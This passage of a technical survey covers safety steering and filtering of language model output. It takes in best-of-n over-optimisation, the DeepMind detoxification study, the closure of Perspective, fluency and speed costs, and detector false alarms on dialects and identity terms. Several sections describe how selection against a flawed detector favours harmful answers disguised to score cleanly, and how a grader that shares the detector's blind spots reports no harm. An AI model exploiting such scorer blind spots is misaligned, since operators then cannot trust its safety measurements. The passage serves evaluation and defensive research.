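*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for when the decline sets in. It concerns correct and incorrect answers, but the same reasoning applies to safe and harmful ones. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the highest of n scores is about μ + σ√(2 log n). Suppose that safe answers have the higher mean, μ_s, and harmful answers have the wider spread, σ_h. The best harmful score catches up with the best safe score at about

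n* = exp((μ_s − μ_h)² / (2(σ_h − σ_s)²))

If the means are 2 apart and the spreads are 1 for safe answers and 2 for harmful ones, the formula gives n* ≈ 7. If the harmful answers' spread is 1.5 instead, n* is about 3,000. So a modest difference in spread can determine whether the problem appears in ordinary use. The formula gives a rough scale, not the best n, and it doesn't account for how rare harmful answers are.

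### HedgeTune and the labels it needs

Khalaf and colleagues first tested their theory on a fault they had created. They had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, took a reward model's scores as the true quality, and reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top-scoring summaries. As n increased, the score kept rising while true quality rose and then collapsed. They also tested soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n answers at random, favoring those with higher scores. With only the top 5 percent of scores reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting did about 10 percent better than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50.

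Their second experiment used errors that arise in training. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, which also measured true quality. Each small model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n grew, and this pattern was more pronounced when the small model had less training data or when a quarter of its labels were noisy. In other runs, true quality fell from the start, so it was best to take a single answer without any selection. In a few, it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. Their conference slides also report gains from tuning the strength on two benchmarks of difficult exam questions, MMLU Pro and GPQA, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. These experiments all measured general quality or correctness, not harm.

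HedgeTune, the method they propose, looks for the turning point. It converts the detector's scores to ranks, estimates the true quality at each rank, and solves for the n at which V(n) stops changing:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

In the disguised answers example, the solution is about 2.4, which rounds to the correct answer, 2. If the curve has several turning points, the solution may be the wrong one.

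An operator runs HedgeTune once, before deployment, and doesn't need access to the base model's weights. HedgeTune needs a set of answers with both the detector's score and a reliable judgement of true quality, from people or from a grader too expensive to run on every answer. Such a set is harder to collect when faults are rare. If 1 percent of answers are disguised, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and nothing in the sample would then lead HedgeTune to limit n. Scoring 10,000 answers and having people read the 100 with the cleanest scores would be much more efficient, since in the example all 100 would be harmful.

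Gui and colleagues looked for such faults in 13 existing reward models on five kinds of task, using public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them in programming, the top-ranked eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. One of these reward models did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others already reduced correctness at n = 2, and had lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points by n = 32. Over-optimisation was therefore uncommon at these values of n, but serious where it occurred.

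The researchers also tested capping n as a remedy. They used half of the prompts to check the top of the ranking and, where it was bad, to choose a cap, then measured the effect on the other half. The caps raised correctness by about 9 points in the six bad combinations and by 0.9 points on average across all 65. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the check on the top ranks did, so it is still a useful test. Neither test can show what happens beyond n = 32. A fault in the top 1 percent of scores has little effect at small n and dominates only when n reaches about 100.

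### DeepMind's study of 2021

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested what happens when three remedies, alone and in combination, push toxicity scores very low, and they checked the results with human raters. Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

For the training filter, the researchers scored every document with Perspective and trained new models without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cut-offs kept 85, 57 and 22 percent of the collection. The output filter was the early-stopping version of best-of-n with up to four draws. Its detector was BERT, a small language model that they fine-tuned on the Civil Comments data. They also used PPLM, with a linear classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition.

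The table gives the toxicity probability on Perspective (at least one toxic continuation in 25), in percent.

| Intervention | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 44 |
| PPLM | 76 | 25 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 41 | 17 |
| Output filter | 31 | 5 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 8 | 1 |
| All three | 8 | 1 |

For the human ratings, the team prepared 300 samples from each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each sample. The raters saw the prompt but judged only whether the continuation added toxicity. Because high-scoring texts had become rare, the researchers included more of them and then weighted the results to correct for this. The continuations were up to 100 tokens long instead of 20. They ended at a full sentence, because cutting a text off at a fixed length can leave a fragment that looks like a swearword.

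Across the methods, average human toxicity ratings and average Perspective scores largely fell together, so the interventions reduced the toxicity people perceived as well as the classifier's score.

Agreement between human ratings and Perspective scores broke down at the top of the scale. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people found far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the interventions grew stronger. After strong intervention, most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. On toxic prompts, the correlation between the two measures in this range was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 after the strictest training filter. These figures are based on few texts, and with all three interventions combined, only three samples scored 0.75 or more.

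Steering can reduce the share of a grader's flags that are correct, even if the grader doesn't change. Suppose that 10,000 unsteered texts include 300 toxic ones that the grader flags and 100 harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so 75 percent of its flags are correct. If steering removes 95 percent of the toxic texts and leaves the harmless ones alone, 15 correct flags and 100 false alarms remain, and only 13 percent of the flags are correct. Optimising the grader's score further will mostly remove harmless text.

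Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring examples from a model with both filters. The examples include a description of a beer (0.90), a review of a lemony drink (0.89) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. That fragment may have raised their Perspective scores. Other false alarms mentioned identity groups.

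The raters also judged the writing. The original model scored 0.98 out of 1 for grammar, 0.98 for comprehensibility and 0.92 for consistency with the prompt. With every intervention, grammar and comprehensibility stayed at 0.97 or 0.98, and consistency ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. PPLM's scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers removed its most repetitive texts before the rating.

The ratings also did not reflect a loss of ability. The strictest training filter lowered accuracy from 50.1 to 34.9 percent on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict words that depend on a long passage. A model less than a third of the size, trained on the unfiltered data, scored 41.9 percent.

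### When the grader shares the detector's mistakes

In the example of the disguised answers, 47 percent of picks are harmful at n = 64. If the steering detector also grades the results, it reports none. A different grader that recognises 80 percent of the disguised answers would report 38 percent, which is too low but enough to warn the operator. The grader needs to be right about the texts that the steering detector gets wrong, even if it is no more accurate overall.

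Two different models can still share the same blind spots. The output filter in the DeepMind study was separate from Perspective, but it learned from comments that Jigsaw had published and labelled. If Jigsaw's raters tended to overlook polite contempt, both models could have learned to overlook it. The training filter was even less independent, because Perspective both selected the training data and scored the result. The human ratings are therefore the study's best evidence that toxicity fell. The noise experiment by Einbinder and colleagues has the same problem, because a language model both labels the training data and scores the answers.

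False alarms shared by the filter and the evaluator also distort the results. If the BERT filter had reacted to "spiciness", as Perspective may have done, it would have removed the harmless beer description, and the evaluation would have counted the improved toxicity score as a gain in safety.

Combining detectors helps only if their errors differ. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) tunes the weights of several scorers on a small set of reliably labelled samples, and reports that the correlation between the scorers' errors plays a key role. Suppose a second detector flags nine in ten of the disguised answers, and the system rejects any answer that either detector flags. Disguised answers that pass both detectors are then only 0.1 percent of all answers, and the share of harmful picks at n = 64 falls from 47 to about 6 percent. If the second detector was trained on the same labels and makes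 the same mistakes, the share stays at 47 percent.

### Perspective's changes and closure

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 18 critique the tool, 83 compare it with other classifiers, 50 use it to measure online discussion, 29 use it to filter training data and 61 use it to evaluate language models. They found this kind of circularity throughout the field, and DExperts is one of their examples. In the circular cases, researchers train a model or a steering method on labels from Perspective's scores and then grade the result with Perspective, so a method that learns Perspective's mistakes gets a better grade for reproducing them.

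Perspective also changed while researchers were using it. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it couldn't announce them all. The rescoring that cut the number of toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts by 49 percent also reordered the 37 models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used collection of language model tests. If a paper compares its new scores with a rival's published ones, a change in Perspective can look like an improvement in steering.

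Researchers will no longer be able to rerun every method after Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, because nobody will be able to score a new text with it or check an old score. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to measure how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on existing texts, but not to grade a new steering method's output.

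Some of the obvious replacements have the same faults. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has a single name that always refers to the latest version, so the model behind it may change. Guard models with downloadable weights can stay fixed, but their verdicts also depend on the policy written in the prompt, and researchers seldom track versions of that policy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. They also ask researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

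### An evaluation that avoids these faults

A fair test would use separate prompts for training the detector, choosing the steering strength and measuring the result. Researchers would run the unsteered model on the last set of prompts, and run every steering method on the same set at several strengths, including some well above the one they plan to use. If harm starts to rise just above the planned strength, the operator has little room for error, and a test at one strength would miss this.

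People would judge the results without knowing which method wrote which text. A random sample gives the overall rate of harm. A second sample should come from the texts that the steering detector scores as cleanest, because over-optimisation concentrates its errors there. To combine the two, researchers weight each group by its share of all texts. In the example of the disguised answers, raters might read 200 of the base model's answers from the top 1 percent of scores and 200 from the rest, and the estimate would be

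0.01 × (harmful share at the top) + 0.99 × (harmful share in the rest)

The same ratings give HedgeTune the information it needs about the top of the ranking, if they come from the prompts used to choose the strength and not from the final test.

Small samples can't reliably distinguish methods that produce harmful text at similar rates. If 4 percent of texts are harmful, an estimate from 300 random texts has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. To distinguish between rates of 3 and 4 percent, researchers would need about 5,300 texts per method, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few teams can afford that many human ratings, and the work is unpleasant. In the DeepMind study, 62 percent of the annotators said that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.

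An automatic grader can reduce the burden if it has a fixed version, its labels come from a different source than the steering detector's, and people check a sample of its grades at every steering strength. Checking only unsteered text isn't enough, because steering changes the texts being graded. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds adversarial prompts and calibration checks to these conditions. Researchers should also keep every text, including the incoherent ones, so that others can grade it again if the grader changes or becomes unavailable.

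Fluency measures can't replace these ratings. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can multiply the perplexity of a text of n tokens by at most

ε^(−1/n)

If a filter were so biased that it accepted a text about female actors only once in 100 million tries, the system would almost never write about them. Yet for a text of 500 tokens, the formula limits the rise in perplexity to less than 4 percent.

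## What steering costs in fluency, usefulness and speed

Steering may make an answer less fluent, less useful or slower to arrive. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a steered answer can be fluent but no longer address the question, and a detector takes time to run even if it never changes a word.

### How steering spoils a sentence

Strong steering can let the score outweigh grammar and meaning. Suppose the text so far is "The boxer threw a", and the base model gives "punch" a probability of 0.9 and "banana" 0.001. A detector that is wary of violence gives "punch" a safety score of 0.70 and "banana" 0.99. Under the exponential rule with steering strength λ, the odds of "banana" against "punch" are

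(0.001 / 0.9) · exp(0.29 · λ)

At λ = 10, "punch" is still 50 times as likely as "banana", but by λ = 24, "banana" is more likely. Most systems limit this damage by choosing only from the 20 or so most likely tokens, which excludes the strangest words but still allows awkward ones.

Even gentle steering can go wrong if it corrects each token without considering how the sentence is likely to continue. After "He was so hungry he", the words "could", "eat" and "a" all look harmless, so a detector that checks only the text so far lets them through. It then flags "horse", and the program picks "sofa" instead. A detector that scored likely endings could have favoured "ordered two dinners" before the program chose "could".

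The base model must then continue from a prefix that it would rarely have generated. After a sentence about a hungry man who could eat a sofa, the next one may well be about furniture. The damage outlasts the intervention because the odd word stays in the prefix, even if the detector flags nothing else.

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, give some evidence that steering harms fluency less when it takes context into account. They tested A-INLP, a debiasing method that removes gender or race information from the token probabilities regardless of context. Three annotators rated the fluency of 200 texts per method from 1 to 5. Plain GPT-2 scored 4.03, A-INLP 2.03, and the researchers' own context-aware method 3.82. The two steering methods differ in other ways too, so context may not explain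 the whole gap.

### Losses at different strengths

Troshin and colleagues ran RAD, the reweighting method with a separate reward model, at several strengths on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. At each step, RAD chose among the 20 most likely tokens. In the table, toxicity is the expected maximum over 25 continuations. MAUVE compares the steered texts as a group with unsteered ones, and a score near 1 means the two groups are hard to tell apart. The researchers computed perplexity with a different model for each base model, so perplexities are comparable only within a column.

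| Steering strength | GPT-2 Large: toxicity | Perplexity | MAUVE | Llama 2 7B: toxicity | Perplexity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 11.7 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 21.8 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 12.1 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 22.6 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 12.6 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 27.7 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 15.0 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 41.3 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 19.1 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 53.7 | 0.65 |

Each further reduction in toxicity comes with a larger rise in perplexity. On GPT-2 Large, raising the steering strength from 10 to 100 lowers toxicity by 0.12 and raises perplexity by 0.9. Going from 100 to 300 lowers toxicity by another 0.05 and raises perplexity by 6.4. Between strengths 10 and 300, perplexity rose 63 percent with the 20 candidate tokens used in the table and doubled with 40. This is consistent with the "banana" example, since a longer shortlist contains more words that score well on the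 detector but don't fit the sentence.

The decline in fluency can be much more sudden. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, shift the activations of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. They learn the direction of the shift from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, so no detector scores the text during generation. With 18 heads of Mistral 7B on the ParaDetox dataset, raising the strength of the shift from 2 to 5 cut average toxicity from 0.29 to 0.05. But perplexity rose from 9.5 to 71.8, and fluency, as rated by a language model, fell from 1.79 to 0.30 out of 2. The low toxicity is hardly a success, because gibberish contains little that a toxicity classifier would flag.

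Milder settings reduce fluency only slightly. Two annotators rated 60 texts from each version of Llama 3 8B without knowing which method had produced them. Compared with no steering, CausalDetox at a moderate strength lowered average fluency from 1.89 to 1.79 out of 2 and the share of toxic texts from 24 to 18 percent.

Coroi's personalised steering of Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity by at most about 0.2, but the prompts came from ordinary conversations, in which few of the likely tokens are toxic. One version penalised only tokens more toxic than the user normally accepts, and it could affect the answer to only about 13 percent of prompts. Steering caused almost no loss of accuracy on a knowledge test, but the test is limited evidence because the model answered each question with a single letter from A to D, and a toxicity classifier should score those letters about equally.

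### Why perplexity misleads

A harmless continuation of a toxic prompt is surprising, so it raises perplexity even when nothing is wrong with it. Suppose the base model continues a hostile prompt harmlessly once in 100 tries, and an ideal filter keeps exactly those continuations. The base model wrote every one of them unaided, so the filter has spoiled nothing. But the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6, spread over perhaps 20 tokens. If the harmless continuations are as varied as the base model's usual ones, their perplexity is higher by a factor of

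100^(1/20) ≈ 1.26

A perplexity of 12 would rise to 15 with no loss of quality.

Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, ran into this problem with their method, ADLM. They add a small trained block to GPT-2 that separates toxic from non-toxic text in the model's latent space, its internal numerical representation. ADLM computes one set of token scores for each kind of text and suppresses tokens that score higher in the toxic set. In the paper's table, ADLM's average perplexity is 160, which is 67 percent higher than the 96 for DExperts, the method with two small expert models. The paper gives this difference as 109 percent, but that figure appears beside a separate increase of 53 percent for DExperts, so both increases are probably relative to unsteered GPT-2.

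By either perplexity figure, ADLM appears to write much worse than DExperts, but 45 people recruited online rated its texts as more grammatical and more fluent than those of DExperts and GeDi. Coherence ratings did not differ significantly.

The high perplexity was at least partly real, though. Kwak and colleagues attribute most of it to incoherent text that the model produces when moving away from a toxic prompt. In one of their examples, a prompt about "the most unbelievable stories" is followed by a sentence about interest in electronic technologies. Each part is fluent, but the two are barely related.

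Repetitive text, by contrast, can have a low perplexity even though it reads badly, because each time a model repeats a phrase, the next repeat becomes easier to predict. A text whose every token has a probability of 0.9 has a perplexity of 1.1, lower than good prose could reach. Researchers therefore also count how many different words or word sequences a text contains. In the same tests, the number of distinct words divided by the length of the text was 0.59 for GPT-2 and 0.32 for GeDi.

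An operator who sees only the average perplexity can't tell whether steering made every answer slightly worse or ruined one in 100. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 12 and one broken text has 1,000, the average is about 22, the same as if every text had a perplexity of 22.

A system can also optimise perplexity directly. Yang and colleagues report that their detoxification method reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 52 to 19 percent and its perplexity from 25.5 to 22.6, so the steered text looked more fluent than the original. They suggest that the toxicity classifier also pushes the model toward more natural sentences. But the method discards any text whose perplexity exceeds a limit and regenerates it with weaker steering, which partly explains the low average. Human raters scored the steered texts slightly lower than the unsteered ones, at 3.77 versus 3.86 out of 5.

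### How many safe answers a filter can disturb

None of these measures counts unnecessary interventions. Value-filtered decoding, which rejects tokens whose prefix value is below a threshold c, has a limit on such interventions that follows from simple arithmetic.

Suppose the base model writes 1,000 answers, and each prompt has a 0.9 chance of a safe one, so about 900 are safe and 100 harmful. A filter marks every answer whose prefix value, the chance of ending safely given the text so far, drops below 0.3 at some point. When an answer first drops that low, it has less than a 30 percent chance of ending safely, so at least 70 percent of the marked answers must be harmful. Only 100 answers are harmful, so the filter marks at most 143, of which at most 43 are safe. It therefore disturbs at most 4.8 percent of the 900 safe answers.

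Einbinder and colleagues prove the general version. If p is the chance that the unsteered answer to a prompt is safe, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) · mean of (1 − p) / p

with the mean taken over the safe cases. At p = 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 allows up to 11 percent, and a threshold of 0.8 up to 44 percent.

The formula gives the same limit for answers of any length, because true prefix values contain no errors that could accumulate over repeated checks.

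Risky prompts strongly affect the mean. If half of the safe answers come from prompts with p = 0.99 and half from prompts with p = 0.5, the limit at c = 0.3 is about 22 percent. For a prompt with p at or below c, the formula gives 100 percent or more, so it sets no useful limit.

### Setting the threshold when the values are estimates

The counting argument fails with a real detector, because an estimated value of 0.3 doesn't guarantee that only 30 percent of such answers end safely. The operator can still control how often the filter disturbs safe answers by using a held-out set of them. To build this set, the operator runs the unsteered base model on prompts that weren't used to train the detector and keeps the safe answers. The detector scores every prefix of each answer, and the operator records the lowest score. A filter with threshold c would have disturbed an answer exactly when its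 lowest score is below c.

Suppose the operator has 99 such answers and accepts a 5 percent rate of unnecessary interventions. The operator then sets c to the fifth-lowest of the 99 recorded scores. A new safe answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that its lowest score falls below c is at most 5 in 100. For n answers and a target rate α, the filter may disturb at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of them, where the brackets mean rounding down.

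This works for any detector, however inaccurate, as long as future prompts resemble the held-out ones. The guarantee holds only on average across prompts, so the filter could disturb half of the safe answers on a rare subject and still meet a 5 percent target. It also depends on how the grader labeled which answers were safe.

An inaccurate detector reduces safety instead. If it gives low scores to many safe answers, the operator has to lower the threshold to avoid intervening on them, and more harmful answers get through. The experiments used a calibration set of 1,000 answers, of which 79 to 86 percent were safe, and the measured rate of unnecessary interventions was close to the target. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on the HH-RLHF dataset with 40 candidate tokens. Without steering, 84 percent of answers were harmless.

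| Target rate of unnecessary interventions | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% | 69 |
| 25% | 90% | 48% | 64% | 65 |
| 45% | 94% | 45% | 44% | 62 |
| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% | 57 |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% | 45 |

At the strictest limit on interventions, the filter made answers no safer, though it still changed 17 percent of them. Safe answers can account for at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so the filter must have changed most of the harmful answers, and most of those seem to have stayed harmful. This estimate is rough because the figures come from samples of different sizes.

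### Helpfulness and similarity

The helpfulness figures need careful interpretation because the grader counted compliance with any request as helpful, even a request for instructions for a crime. It counted refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful. When the filter replaces a harmful answer with a refusal, harmlessness therefore rises and helpfulness falls. This effect could account for all of the fall in helpfulness from 50 to 42 percent, which is also only slightly larger than its margin of error. On BeaverTails, helpfulness fell from 57 to 47 percent between the same two settings, while harmlessness rose from about 87 to 95 percent.

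A fluent, safe answer can still fail to address the question. When one user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the filtered model offered advice on learning about gemstones and jewellery-making. Few people would regret that change, but a similar answer would fail a novelist who had asked for help with a heist scene.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS by plotting harmlessness against helpfulness over a range of settings. The filter's curves were as good or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF prompts where the unsteered answer was already safe, the other methods reduced helpfulness and safety, while the filter showed no significant loss. All the methods performed about equally well when the unsteered answer was unsafe.

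The filter's largest lead was in similarity to the unsteered answer. The researchers used a small model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how closely the vectors of the steered and unsteered answers point in the same direction, which is called cosine similarity. The filter's answers were closest to the originals on all three datasets. The other methods changed every answer, at least slightly.

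Part of this lead probably comes from how the programs draw tokens. The filter keeps the base model's first token whenever that token passes, so it can reproduce the original answer word for word. Controlled Decoding draws a group of candidates and then draws again from that group, so it would usually produce a different answer even at a steering strength of zero. Two unsteered answers to the same prompt also differ, so their similarity would be a fairer baseline for judging how much the steering changed.

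### Computing cost

The extra computation depends mainly on how much text the detector processes for each token the base model writes. With a scorer of 1.1 billion parameters and a base model of 7 billion, as in one of Troshin and colleagues' setups, RAD's separate calls for 20 candidate tokens take about three times as much arithmetic (20 × 1.1 / 7) as writing the token. Troshin and colleagues' single-call version takes about 0.16 times as much as writing the token. A graphics processor can handle many candidates in parallel, so the difference in waiting time is smaller than the difference in arithmetic.

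The single-call scorer matches RAD at ordinary steering strengths but loses more fluency at very high ones. On GPT-2 Large at a strength of 50, both had a perplexity of about 12. At 300, toxicity was almost equal, but RAD's perplexity was 19.1 and the single-call scorer's was 45.8. Training the single-call scorer to reproduce RAD's scores, instead of training it directly on the labelled comments, lowered that perplexity to 24.5.

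A classifier that reads in both directions also needs more computation than RAD's left-to-right scorer, because it has to reread the whole text for every candidate token, while RAD's scorer processes only the new token. For an answer of 128 tokens with 20 candidates at each step, the bidirectional classifier processes about 165,000 tokens and RAD's scorer processes 2,560.

Two sets of measurements from 2022 show the practical effect. The hardware is old, so the ratios within each column matter more than the absolute times.

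| Method | Seconds per 100 texts (Kwak and colleagues) | Seconds per token (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| GeDi | 10.5 | 0.03 |
| DExperts | 24.0 | 0.10 |
| PPLM | 206.6 | 1.40 |
| The researchers' own method | 5.5 | 0.59 to 0.70 |

PPLM is the slowest in both tests because it computes gradients. GeDi took three times as long as plain GPT-2 in one test and no longer in the other. The size of the base model probably explains the difference, since a small scorer adds little time to a large model but can take longer to run than a small base model. DExperts also needed more memory in Yang and colleagues' test, using 11.5 gigabytes compared with 4.5 for the base model alone.

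Probes add almost no arithmetic, but the base model has to process a candidate before a probe can score it. If the candidate passes, the model reuses the resulting activations to choose the next token; otherwise the computation is wasted. Einbinder and colleagues therefore draw one token and fetch the other 39 candidates only if it is rejected. A stricter filter rejects more tokens, which is why speed in the table above falls from 69 to 45 tokens per second. In a version built on vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently, strictness made little difference to speed, but using more candidates still slowed generation.

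Checking whole passages instead of each token requires fewer detector calls but discards more text after each rejection. If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of containing something the detector rejects, redrawing single tokens adds about 1 percent to the number of tokens generated. At that rate, a 20-token passage passes 82 percent of the time, so the base model writes an average of 1.2 drafts per passage. A whole answer of 200 tokens passes only 13 percent of the time and needs about 7.5 drafts.

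## False alarms on dialects, identity terms and specialist subjects

A model steered by a risk detector can keep its average fluency and still write badly about some groups of people, or for users of some dialects, because the detector raises more false alarms on text about those groups or in those dialects. Scientists who ask technical questions run into a similar problem.

### How a detector learns the wrong signal

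A classifier learns which words tend to appear in texts labelled toxic. Abusive comments often name the group they attack, so the classifier treats the group's name as a sign of toxicity. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 comments in a training set are toxic, and the word "Muslim" appears in 50 of the toxic comments and 100 of the harmless ones. One in three comments containing the word is then toxic, compared with one in ten overall. A classifier that relied on this word alone would give "My neighbour is Muslim" a risk of 0.33.

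Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, call this sampling bias and distinguish it from annotation bias, which comes from the raters. Many raters don't know African-American English and misjudge it as toxic, so its ordinary grammar and spelling also come to predict the toxic label.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review early evidence of dialect bias. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. Annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the labelling. Davidson and colleagues found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

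When the detector steers decoding, this error suppresses harmless words. Suppose the base model continues "My new neighbour is" with "Muslim" 10 percent of the time. The detector above gives that word a safety score of 0.67 and the alternatives about 0.90. Under the exponential rule, the word's probability falls to about 1 percent at a steering strength of 10, and to about 0.1 percent at 20. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 removes it.

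If a user writes in African-American English, the detector may score the whole prefix as risky, whatever token comes next. Reweighting cancels the penalty that all candidates share, but it still favors those that leave the dialect or topic, so the answer drifts. A filter may reject every candidate. A system that halts on risky text may block the prompt before the model writes anything.

### The 2021 study by Xu and colleagues

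Xu and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium. Three use a detector: PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that returns the least toxic of ten continuations. The fourth, DAPT, fine-tunes the model on non-toxic text. The researchers trained all four on Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, after removing comments that 10 to 50 percent of raters called toxic.

The researchers first measured perplexity on existing tweets. They used non-toxic tweets in what they call White-aligned English, equivalents of those tweets in African-American English, and 1,000 tweets that Perspective had scored as non-toxic and that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities.

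The perplexity gap between the dialects grew with the steering strength. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English, and strong GeDi steering raised that ratio to almost 400. At GeDi's default strength the perplexities were nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a hundredth of that strength.

Part of the rise in perplexity arose because the detectors were trained on website comments and the test used tweets. But this mismatch affects both dialects, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them. The selection of tweets may have made the gap look smaller. Perspective was used to select the non-toxic tweets, and if it has the same bias, it will have excluded some of the harmless African-American English that the detectors handle worst.

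For the human evaluation, the models generated 30-token continuations of the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all except DAPT reduced fluency. More than 80 percent of annotators found GeDi's text less on topic than plain GPT-2's.

Every quality measure was worse on the African-American English prompts, and topicality fell the most. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for topicality half as often on these prompts as on the White-aligned ones. One prompt began a story about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman. GeDi continued the African-American English version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

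Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample, and GPT-2 Medium is a very weak model by current standards. But the four methods share little besides their training labels, so the labels are the most likely cause. A user who gets nonsense in reply may learn to write in another dialect, which Xu and colleagues consider a harm in itself. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

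The DeepMind study of the same year, by Welbl and colleagues, found similar effects, mostly in models trained on filtered data. Of the strictest filter's continuations that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Filtering also created a bias that the original model didn't have. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on female actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest for the original model to predict, but filtering worsened predictions on it the most.

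Perspective's automatic scores exaggerated one of the differences between dialects. When prompted with tweets, the filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22 percent for African-American English and 14 percent for White-aligned English. When people rated 100 continuations per dialect, the average toxicity was 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Why average loss can hide the damage

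Researchers often report average loss per token, the natural logarithm of perplexity, as evidence that steering did little harm. This average is nearly useless for judging the harm done by a filter that accepts or rejects whole texts.

A filter that accepts every text with a probability of at least ε leaves each text at least ε times as likely as before, because redrawing after a rejection can only add to its chances. Expressed as loss, the DeepMind study's limit on perplexity therefore allows a rise per token, on a text of n tokens, of at most

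−ln(ε) / n

With ε = 0.25 and n = 100, the rise is at most 0.014. The DeepMind base model had a loss of 2.40 on ordinary web text, so a change of this size would be easy to overlook.

Suppose one answer in ten mentions a disability, and the filter rejects three in four of those answers and nothing else. Answers that mention a disability then fall from 10 to 2.7 percent of the output. If each answer is 100 tokens long, the loss on those answers rises by only 0.013 per token. The average loss over all answers rises by only 0.0006 per token, because the other answers become slightly more likely.

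Welbl and colleagues therefore caution that a large difference in loss between groups shows a bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. In their own tests, output filtering raised the loss by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, which is only weak evidence that the filter treated the groups alike.

Damage to rare kinds of text is also hard to see in averages. African-American English makes up about 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, the DeepMind model's training data. The model's loss on tweets in this dialect was 5.53. If steering doubled that loss, and every document counted equally, the average loss over C4 would rise by only 0.004.

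Reweighting can penalise a dialect at every token instead of once per text, so the damage is easier to see in the loss on text in that dialect. Under the exponential rule, with scores between 0 and 1, the loss can rise by up to λ per token, which at λ = 5 would multiply perplexity by about 150. A more direct check, which works for any method, is to run the steered and unsteered systems on the same prompts and count how often each group appears in the answers.

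### What current detectors flag

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* and found that the services still relied on identity terms. In a test on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about minority groups, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. The audit also found that the services too often flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate speech and often quote it.

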